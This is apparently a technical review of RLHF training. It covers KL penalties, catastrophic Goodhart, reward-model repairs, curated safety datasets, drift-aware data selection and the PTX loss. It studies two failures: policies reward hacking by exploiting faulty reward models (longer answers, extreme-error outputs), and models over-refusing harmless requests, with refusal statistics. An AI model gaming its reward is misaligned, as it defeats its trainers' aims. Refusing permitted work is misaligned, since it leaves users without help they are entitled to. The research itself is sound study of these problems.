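If the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, developers have to choose β as they would choose a stopping point, using an independent measure of quality. If β is too small, the policy moves past the point where quality peaks, and if it is too large, the policy never reaches that point. The penalty is still more convenient than early stopping because it constrains the policy even when nobody is monitoring the run.

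Later experiments confirm that the KL penalty can matter a great deal. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise posts and had a judge model compare the results with human summaries. The SFT model won 25.6% of the comparisons. PPO with a KL penalty won 40.2%, at a divergence of 9.2 nats. Without the penalty, the policy diverged by 192.6 nats and won only 7.2%, far less than the SFT model it started from. Stopping the unpenalised run at about 9 nats might have worked just as well as the penalty, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

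The penalty was less useful against one common exploit, writing longer answers. *ODIN* (2024) trained the seven-billion-parameter chatbot Vicuna with many combinations of settings and compared the quality of its answers at equal average length. A larger penalty coefficient β prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy also stayed closer to its starting point and its quality score fell. Once the researchers capped the reward for any single answer, changing β made little difference at lengths near the starting model's. This fits the early-stopping account, since β limited both the exploit and the improvement.

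### When rare, extreme errors make the penalty useless

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. Its main result is that the KL penalty's protection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Incomes and stock-market losses are familiar examples. If the reward model's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

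The proof builds such a policy. Choose a threshold $t$ and let $q(t)$ be the reference model's probability of producing a response with a reward above it. Now raise the total probability of those responses to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and scale all the others down slightly. Each of the favoured responses is worth at least $t$, so together they add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is approximately

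$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

The logarithm grows as the favoured responses become rarer under the reference model, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than $t$, so dividing it by $t$ makes the KL penalty approach zero. The table shows the penalty for $c = 10$ with a heavy tail, $q(t) = t^{-3}$, and a light one, $q(t) = e^{-t}$. In every row, the average reward rises by at least about 10.

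| Threshold $t$ | Share of the policy's responses above it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In the last row the policy behaves like the reference model in all but one response in 100,000. Its average proxy reward is much higher, but if true quality is light-tailed, its average true quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation brings no real benefit, not that the model becomes dangerous.

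An adaptive β that holds the policy at a target divergence, like the controller Ziegler and colleagues used, would probably not help. In Kwa and colleagues' toy model, the policy can raise its reward at a fixed divergence by making its exploits more extreme. To stay at that divergence, it has to exploit less often or give up ordinary quality, and once the reward is large, giving up quality yields more reward.

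Light-tailed errors are much less troublesome, because a policy with limited KL divergence can then gain only a limited amount of reward, and almost none when the divergence is close to zero. Suppose the errors are also independent of quality. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, where $U$ is the learned reward, $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. Because of independence, the error factor does not affect how the quality factor shifts probability towards good responses. The distribution of true quality is therefore the same as with a perfect reward model, and lowering $\beta$ raises average quality without limit, as long as the quality of possible responses has no upper bound.

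The independence condition is easy to break. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores excellent and terrible responses exactly right, but makes light-tailed errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving quality.

### The tails of two real reward models

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on the reward models developers use. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the seven-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were both close to a normal distribution, which has light tails.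 Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers gave that result less weight because a language model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens.

Sampling rarely finds extreme values, so they also searched for high-reward sequences with an algorithm that changes tokens step by step. The best sequence it found had a reward of only 2.24, and Llama's log-probability of producing it was −1,339.70. Suppose a policy copied Llama 99% of the time and produced this sequence the other 1%. The KL divergence would be about 0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61), or 13.35 nats. (The paper's formula has a sign error that would make this number negative, but its printed result is correct.) The average reward would rise by 0.019 if Llama's usual reward is 0.33, as in the paper's formula, or by 0.026 if it is −0.33, as the printed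 result implies. Either gain is very small for a divergence of 13.35 nats, which is also the divergence from choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses.

These tests make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two models, but they don't rule it out. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. However, training might not find the low-divergence policies in the theorem, because they are only some of the policies with very high reward. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow large in practice.

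The theorem does not apply when the reward is bounded. By a standard inequality, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference model can gain at most a tenth of the reward's total range. However, capping the reward can do harm when large values are real. For example, if trainers capped a stock-trading agent's reward for profit, the agent would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

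Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not have produced the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are probably connected, so that the features which earn a response undeserved reward also make it worse. If they are right, over-optimisation in today's systems comes mostly from this connection, which checking a reward model's tails would not detect.

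### What closeness to the reference model leaves open

The reference model can also limit how well the KL penalty works. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a reference model that imitates a trusted person need not exclude new bad behaviour. The imitator can predict the person's actions with near certainty in familiar situations but not in unprecedented ones, where a well-calibrated imitator has to assign some probability to actions the person would never take.

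A policy can then choose one of those actions and incur only a small KL penalty. If the imitator gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, taking it every time produces a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is less than the 10-nat target in one of Ziegler and colleagues' story tasks, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.69 units of reward. Capping the reward wouldn't prevent this, because the argument doesn't depend on extreme rewards. Cohen and colleagues judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes it. They propose forbidding whatever the trusted person might not do, which is much stricter than discouraging what the person probably wouldn't do.

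Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, propose penalising differences in which states the trained and reference policies visit, and how often, instead of differences in their actions. A penalty on actions can miss important changes in long tasks, because slight changes in each action can lead to a completely different state. For example, a driver who turns the wheel one degree too far at every moment soon leaves the road. The proposal makes little difference for a chatbot writing one answer, because the finished text is the state that matters and a penalty on whole responses already covers it. It matters more for agents that act over many steps.

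Changing from actions to states is not enough, because Kwa and colleagues show that their theorem applies to KL divergence over states as well. In a later version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x \frac{\big(P(x) - Q(x)\big)^2}{Q(x)}$$

The chi-squared divergence penalises sharp increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more heavily than the KL divergence does, because it has no logarithm to reduce their effect. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy in the second row has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. In the last row, the KL divergence is almost zero, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

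The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee that doesn't require light tails. Suppose the proxy reward and true quality have a correlation of $r$ on the reference model's outputs, and measure every gain in standard deviations of those outputs. The proxy can then be split into a part that follows true quality and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain, so

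$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward can account for at most 0.6 of the proxy gain. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain. The guarantee requires only finite variances, and developers can estimate the correlation by having people rate the reference model's own outputs. However, it is useful only when the fine-tuned model stays very close to the reference model. Fine-tuning routinely makes some responses thousands of times more likely, which makes the chi-squared divergence enormous.

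### Repairing the reward instead

All these penalties leave the faulty reward in place, so other researchers have tried to correct it. *ODIN* addresses the reward's bias towards length. In the human comparisons set aside for testing, people preferred the longer answer 66% of the time. An ordinary reward model relied too heavily on length, picking the right answer 86.8% of the time when the preferred answer was longer but only 39.3% when it was shorter.

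The remedy is to train a reward model with two outputs that add up to the full score. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and reinforcement learning then uses only the second. This removed nearly all of the correlation between reward and length, and lowered the reward model's overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. At equal length, policies trained on the corrected reward did better than those trained on the ordinary reward, even when the latter were trained with a length penalty or a cap on the reward. However, the new reward model was still right only 45.4% of the time when the shorter answer was better. The method also requires developers to know which feature the policy will exploit.

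Xu and colleagues aim to correct reward model errors that nobody has identified. They start with an ordinary reward model and a policy that picks the best of 64 responses according to that model. They then adjust the reward model to lower the scores of the chosen responses relative to those of the SFT model's responses, while still requiring it to predict the human preferences in the training data. As the reward model changes, so do the chosen responses, and the process repeats. Responses lose high scores that the preference data don't support. This makes the reward model pessimistic, meaning that it tends to underrate responses it has little evidence about.

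| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward, the policy reached a KL divergence of 114 nats without losing quality, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. On summaries, the method scored only 0.6 points higher than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, too little to count as an improvement. It did better at writing positive film reviews, where the researchers knew the true reward, achieving 98.3% of the possible score against 91.8% for PPO with the penalty. Both tests used small models and a fixed set of preferences.

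Wang and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores for a prompt could be wrong by some total amount, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy one could have chosen knowing the correct scores. If two answers have nearly equal scores, a small error could reverse their order, so the policy hedges by keeping some probability on both. An answer with a much lower score gets no probability until the assumed error is large enough to make it competitive.

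The trained model was a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored by a separate reward model that agreed with the training reward on 85.7% of pairs. Averaged over five seeds, the robust method reached a peak gain of 1.43 on the separate model, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Averaging several reward models reached 0.94. A more familiar kind of robust training, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached 0.79, apparently because it was too conservative to benefit from the reward model's accurate scores.

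None of the main runs in that comparison had a KL penalty, so the results don't show whether the robust method beats a well-chosen β. The figures are also peak scores, which the researchers could identify only because they had the second reward model. When the robust policy's score from that model peaked, its training reward had risen by 2.53, but more than a third of that gain was absent from the second model's score.

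Another option is to collect new human comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score. This assumes that the constants stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

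### Why keep a penalty at all?

Wang and colleagues argue against the penalty most directly, saying that maximising a faulty reward over a smaller set of policies is still maximising a faulty reward. They call KL regularisation "a last-resort hedge", which limits the damage but does not fix the reward. Xu and colleagues add that it excludes good policies that are far from the reference policy.

Both points are fair, but a hedge is useful against errors that nobody has found. A correction for length does nothing about flattery, and a pessimistic reward model learns only from the exploits that its own search turns up. A KL penalty works without any knowledge of the error. Wang and colleagues themselves rely on an inequality that shows how much protection it can give. If $h$ is the size of the reward model's error on a response, then for any positive number $\lambda$

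$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

The second term depends only on the reference model, so the average error can grow only as the policy moves away from that model. The inequality also holds for signed errors. If the errors on the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the policy's average overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is about 4.5 at 10 nats and 19.6 at 192.6 nats. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent of quality. With heavy-tailed errors, the second term is infinite and the bound is useless, as the theorem of Kwa and colleagues suggests.

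The bound is loose, and an average overestimate of 4.5 standard deviations would be very bad. The bound still supports combining a penalty with a better reward, and using a smaller β than an uncorrected reward would need. In the summarisation tests, adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. A weaker penalty would probably have lowered it less, but Xu and colleagues report only one penalised result for each reward model.

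## How curated instruction data are chosen, and how much is needed

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but teaching it when not to refuse is harder because a harmless request can share its topic or wording with a harmful one. A balanced instruction set therefore needs four kinds of example, and the table gives an invented request and answer for each.

| Kind of example | Request | Answer to train on | What it teaches |
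|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | How do I steal a parked car? | Declines, explains that this is theft, and offers help with getting into one's own locked car | Some requests should not get help |
| Safe answer to a sensitive question | How do thieves steal keyless cars? | Explains in outline that they relay the key's signal, and recommends a pouch that blocks it | A risky topic can get a useful answer that would not equip a thief |
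| Harmless request that looks harmful | How do I steal second base? | Explains when a baseball runner should set off | The word "steal" is not a reason to refuse |
| Ordinary helpful reply | How do I change a flat tyre? | Lists the steps | Caution should not spread to everything else |

Many public safety datasets lack at least one kind of example. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, list what the main ones contain. BeaverTails has 334,000 question–answer pairs but no examples designed to counter over-refusal. FalseReject's 15,000 training examples are all harmless requests that look harmful. WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples include both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. Trainers usually take the ordinary replies from a general instruction set such as Alpaca, whose answers a language model wrote.

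### A few hundred refusals among 20,000 examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how the amount of safety data affects a model. They took 2,000 questions from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers and turned them into instructions. For example, a question about breaking into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5 wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and trained three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on the mixtures.

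Trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a model trained on human ratings, began to fall with 100 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training mixture, reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored between 76.9% and 77.3% with every mixture.

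Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues tested it on 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of requests with alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Fifty prompts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but later experiments with larger tests found the same problem.

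### Smaller sets, chosen more strictly

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a set of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They selected it in five steps:

1. They pooled about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories of harm, each with its own written policy.
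3. DeepSeek R1 received each request with the relevant policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples earned full marks on all three.
5. The researchers removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

They then fine-tuned five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all previously trained to imitate R1. The average share of safe responses across four tests rose from 54.0% to 94.0%, while the average score on five reasoning tests fell from 61.2% to 60.1%.

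The content of the examples mattered more than their number. Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, on the two smallest models. Training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples produced 67% safe responses on average, training on all 40,000 produced 71%, and training on STAR-1's 1,000 produced 92%. A thousand lower-scoring examples from the STAR-1 pipeline produced 80%, so strict scoring accounts for about 12 points of the lead. The policies given to R1 may explain much of the rest, but STAR-1 and SafeChain also contain different requests.

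Those safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. On XSTest, two of the STAR-1 models answered only 68.9% of the harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and added up to 915 of these to the training data. The models then answered 78.1% of the harmless prompts, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

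Li and colleagues included look-alikes from the start. Their set, Less is Safer (LIS), has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless look-alikes. They chose the safety examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as biological weapons. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on harmful prompts than on Alpaca prompts. An algorithm then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word, a measure that avoided favouring long, elaborate prompts. To make the look-alikes, they had a language model rewrite seed prompts until a safety classifier flagged them but a stronger model still classified them as harmless.

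The table gives average error rates on six tests with harmful requests and five with harmless ones. LIS's safety examples came from the TRIDENT-Edge set.

| Training set | Examples | Look-alikes | Llama 3.1: unsafe answers | Llama 3.1: over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B: unsafe answers | Qwen3.5-9B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | Yes | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random part | 2,400 | No | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
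| TRIDENT-Edge, whole | 19,000 | No | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | Yes | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Discarding seven-eighths of TRIDENT-Edge at random made almost no difference to Llama's safety but affected Qwen's more. LIS roughly halved over-refusal compared with either version of TRIDENT-Edge, but led to more harmful answers. Li and colleagues rank LIS first on a score that gives the two kinds of error similar weight. A developer who considers one harmful answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer TRIDENT-Edge.

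### Safety data within a full recipe

Developers of general assistants combine safety sets with other training data. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that open recipes such as Tülu 3 mix safety examples into much broader data. They also evaluated a newer open recipe, OLMo 3, at successive stages of training, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

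| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came with SFT. The SFT data contain much besides safety examples, so the figures don't show how much those examples contributed. The unsafe rate then rose in both branches during DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not bring the Instruct model's rate back down to its SFT level. A safety mixture that works well at one stage may therefore not be enough by the end of training.

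Latif and colleagues also made a three-billion-parameter reasoning model safer with only 30 training prompts and no example answers. They tried many small random changes to the weights and moved towards those that scored best with a judge model, which gave high scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully. The same model scored the final test, so some of the gain may reflect how that model scores answers.

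### Selecting task examples by their predicted side effects

Developers can also reduce drift by choosing which task examples to train on. Some selection methods compare the loss of an aligned model with that of a misaligned model on each example. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how far training on each example would shift the model's behaviour outside the task. The method needs a large pool of candidate examples, a small target set that demonstrates the skill to improve, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's outputs should stay the same.

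Let $\Delta\theta$ be a small change in the model's weights. The KL divergence between the original and the changed model on the reference prompts, with the original model first, is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the outputs on those prompts are to each direction of change in the weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target set, the predicted improvement is $-g^\top\Delta\theta$. SAFE-DRIFT looks for the update that solves

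$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^\top\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho, \quad \|\Delta\theta\| \le \epsilon$$

Here ρ is the drift budget, and ε keeps the step small enough for the approximations to hold. When both limits constrain the update, the best update points in the direction $-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and α is set so that the update uses exactly the drift budget.

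In a toy model from the paper, two directions help the target equally, but moving in the first causes 25 times as much drift as moving equally far in the second. With α = 1, the formula divides the first component by 26 and the second by 2, so the update goes 13 times as far in the second direction. Compared with a step of length 1 straight towards the target, a step of the same length in the adjusted direction reduces the drift from 6.5 nats to 0.57 and the predicted gain by 24%.

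Each candidate example has its own gradient, which predicts how training on it would change the weights. SAFE-DRIFT adds examples one at a time so that their combined effect approximates the ideal update, and it penalises mismatches more heavily in directions that cause drift. It can therefore choose an example with fewer side effects over one that helps the target. To make the calculation feasible, Jung and colleagues reduce the gradients to between 80 and 640 directions.

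If the divergence stayed within the drift budget ρ, the probability of any given kind of bad output on the reference prompts could rise by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ on average. This limit is 0.2 percentage points for the budget of 0.00001 used in the programming experiment and 71 points for the budget of 1 used in the medical one. The measured divergence in the programming experiment, however, was 0.0127 nats, more than a thousand times the budget, probably in large part because the budget applies to one planned step and training takes many.

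Jung and colleagues therefore recommend choosing ρ by testing the trained model. Predicted drift is still useful for comparing runs. Its rank correlation with measured drift was 0.97 in the medical experiment and 0.67 in one on emotional-support conversations.

The researchers compared SAFE-DRIFT with random selection and three other selectors, using seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. LESS picks examples whose gradients resemble those of the target data, DSIR picks examples with similar wording to the target data, and Prismatic favours examples with varied gradients. On medical questions, models trained on SAFE-DRIFT's selections lost 3.8 points on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 for the other methods, but they gained only 1.5 points on the medical test, compared with 2.1 to 3.9. In programming, they gained nearly as much as those trained with the best alternative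 and had the smallest average change in a measure of stereotyping, although results varied more between random seeds than between most of the methods.

The emotional support target conflicted little with the reference task. SAFE-DRIFT improved on the target about as much as the others did, and its score on school mathematics rose more, by 8.4 points compared with 6.4 to 7.2.

Jung and colleagues also added a KL penalty on the reference data to the SFT loss when training on the examples that LESS and Prismatic selected. The table shows the medical results, which come from a different evaluation than the 1.5-point gain above.

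| Selector | KL penalty | Change on medical test | Change on reference tests | KL on reference data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | Yes | +3.0 points | +0.9 points | 1.53 |
| LESS | Yes | +2.1 points | +0.7 points | 1.97 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | No | +3.4 points | −3.5 points | 4.00 |
| DSIR | No | +3.6 points | −8.1 points | 4.21 |

Prismatic with the penalty drifted much less than SAFE-DRIFT. Its medical gain was 0.4 points smaller, well within the variation between seeds. In this experiment, a direct penalty on drift protected the model better than predicting drift in advance. The comparison doesn't include SAFE-DRIFT's selection combined with a penalty, although developers could use both.

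SAFE-DRIFT beat replay, which mixes reference examples into the task data. In programming, the other selectors gained between 1.3 and 5.2 points with replay, while SAFE-DRIFT gained 13.2 without it and drifted less. But the replayed examples were sentences from a stereotype test, half of them stereotyped, so the result is weak evidence about replaying well-chosen instruction data. None of the four experiments used refusals as the behaviour to protect.

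### Where curated sets fall short

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate drift in behaviour that the reference set doesn't cover. Safety examples have similar gaps, which even a change of grammar can expose. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on their original questions instead of the same questions rewritten as instructions, it complied more often with harmful instructions. Training on an equal mix of questions and instructions largely avoided the problem.

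Automatic filtering can create further gaps in the data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps a harmful prompt only if a model produces a refusal that passes a check. The pipeline may therefore discard the requests that the model is most likely to fulfil. One fix is to attach a topic-neutral refusal taken from another prompt. Another, which takes more compute, is to keep generating responses to the original prompt while steering the model more strongly towards refusal. According to the paper, too few harmless examples can also lead a model to refuse a whole topic.

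Stock refusals can cause over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples and split each response into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They trained base models on different versions of these responses, along with 1,024 Alpaca examples.

| Safety responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful prompts answered | Mistral 7B: harmless prompts answered | Mistral 7B: harmful prompts answered |
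|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

The harmless prompts come from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct. With the usual format, the Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim argue that when the same opening follows every harmful prompt, the model learns to associate it with superficial cues such as the words "blow up". A reason that names the act gives the model more information about what makes the request harmful. Training on reasons alone slightly increased compliance with harmful requests in this test, but on four harder tests the resulting models were about as safe as those trained on the usual format. These results suggest that filling gaps with borrowed, topic-neutral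 refusals could make over-refusal worse.

Training answers can also be in a style that doesn't suit the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the STAR-1 training data, the average safety rate of three reasoning models fell from 92.7% to 74.3%. For three ordinary assistants, which answer directly, it rose from 93.1% to 96.7%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning format interfered with the assistants' earlier safety training, but they did not test this. Training a model on its own responses, called on-policy data, avoids most of this mismatch.

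When another model writes the answers, the new model can pick up its habits as well as its caution. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7B-chat, whose training data included Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations. It often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand them and asking the user to rephrase, rather than by refusing, and this response is common in those conversations. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed GPT-3.5's responses for safety and appropriateness before training on them, but reading answers one at a time may not catch such a habit, because a stock apology looks harmless in a single answer and causes trouble only when hundreds of answers repeat it.

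## Adding curated data to the reinforcement-learning stage

Curated answers enter reinforcement learning through the PTX loss, which trainers combine with the reward and the KL penalty in a single objective.

### What each term of the combined objective does

Let $D$ be the prompts for reinforcement learning and $S$ a set of curated prompts $x'$ with fixed answers $y'$. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim S}\big[\ln \pi(y'|x')\big]$$

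The coefficient γ sets the weight of the PTX loss. If $S$ contains ordinary pretraining text, there is no prompt and the model learns to predict the whole passage. With $u$ for the log-probability difference between the policy and the reference model, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[(r - \beta u)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y|x)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim S}\big[\nabla \ln\pi(y'|x')\big]$$

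The reward and the KL penalty both apply to responses the policy has just generated for prompts in $D$. The PTX loss makes the curated answers more likely, regardless of what the policy would have generated.

If $D$ contains only mathematics problems, the KL penalty is never computed on the model's response to a request for help with a burglary. It can help preserve the model's refusal of that request only indirectly, through the weights that the model uses both to refuse and to solve mathematics problems. A PTX loss protects the refusal directly if $S$ contains a similar refusal.

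The KL penalty and the PTX loss also behave differently on the same prompt. In the two-word example from the first section, the reference model answers the burglary request with "No" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%. Suppose the curated answer is "No". The table shows how the two terms respond as the policy stops refusing, with β = γ = 1. "Pull" is how strongly each term's gradient raises the log-odds of "No", which is log(P("No")/P("Sure")).

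| Policy's probability of "No" | KL penalty (nats) | Pull of the KL penalty | PTX loss (nats) | Pull of the PTX loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.07 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 2.30 | 0.001 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

The KL penalty cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, because the reference model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.1. Once refusals are rare, the penalty is close to that limit and barely pulls the policy back toward the reference model. The PTX loss has no upper limit and pulls the policy toward refusal most strongly when refusals are rarest. It keeps doing so even when the policy matches the reference model, which can lead to over-refusal.

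Sampling weakens the KL penalty further. If the policy refuses 1% of the time and generates 16 responses to the prompt, there is an 85% chance that none is a refusal. All 16 then contain "Sure" and incur the same penalty, so an algorithm that compares each response with the average makes no correction.

Lambert explains the difference using the two directions of KL divergence, with SFT sampling from the target distribution and reinforcement learning sampling from the policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) applies this distinction to a model with an old behaviour and a new one. SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, but if a fraction λ of the examples are old, the model retains the old behaviour with weight λ. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, replaying old samples leaves the optimum unchanged and helps only by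 ensuring that small batches contain the old behaviour. A PTX loss does change the optimum because it adds an SFT term to the objective.

### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared the two measures when they trained InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.02 produced answers that people preferred, but the model did worse than GPT-3, its base model, on several public benchmarks. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax".

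To reduce the drop in performance on public NLP benchmarks during RLHF, Ouyang et al. (2022) added a next-token loss on random samples of GPT-3's pretraining data, weighted by γ = 27.8, and named the resulting models PPO-ptx. Each run used 256,000 sampled responses and about two million pretraining examples. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples.

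| Test | GPT-3 | PPO with KL penalty | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| TruthfulQA, answers both true and informative | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

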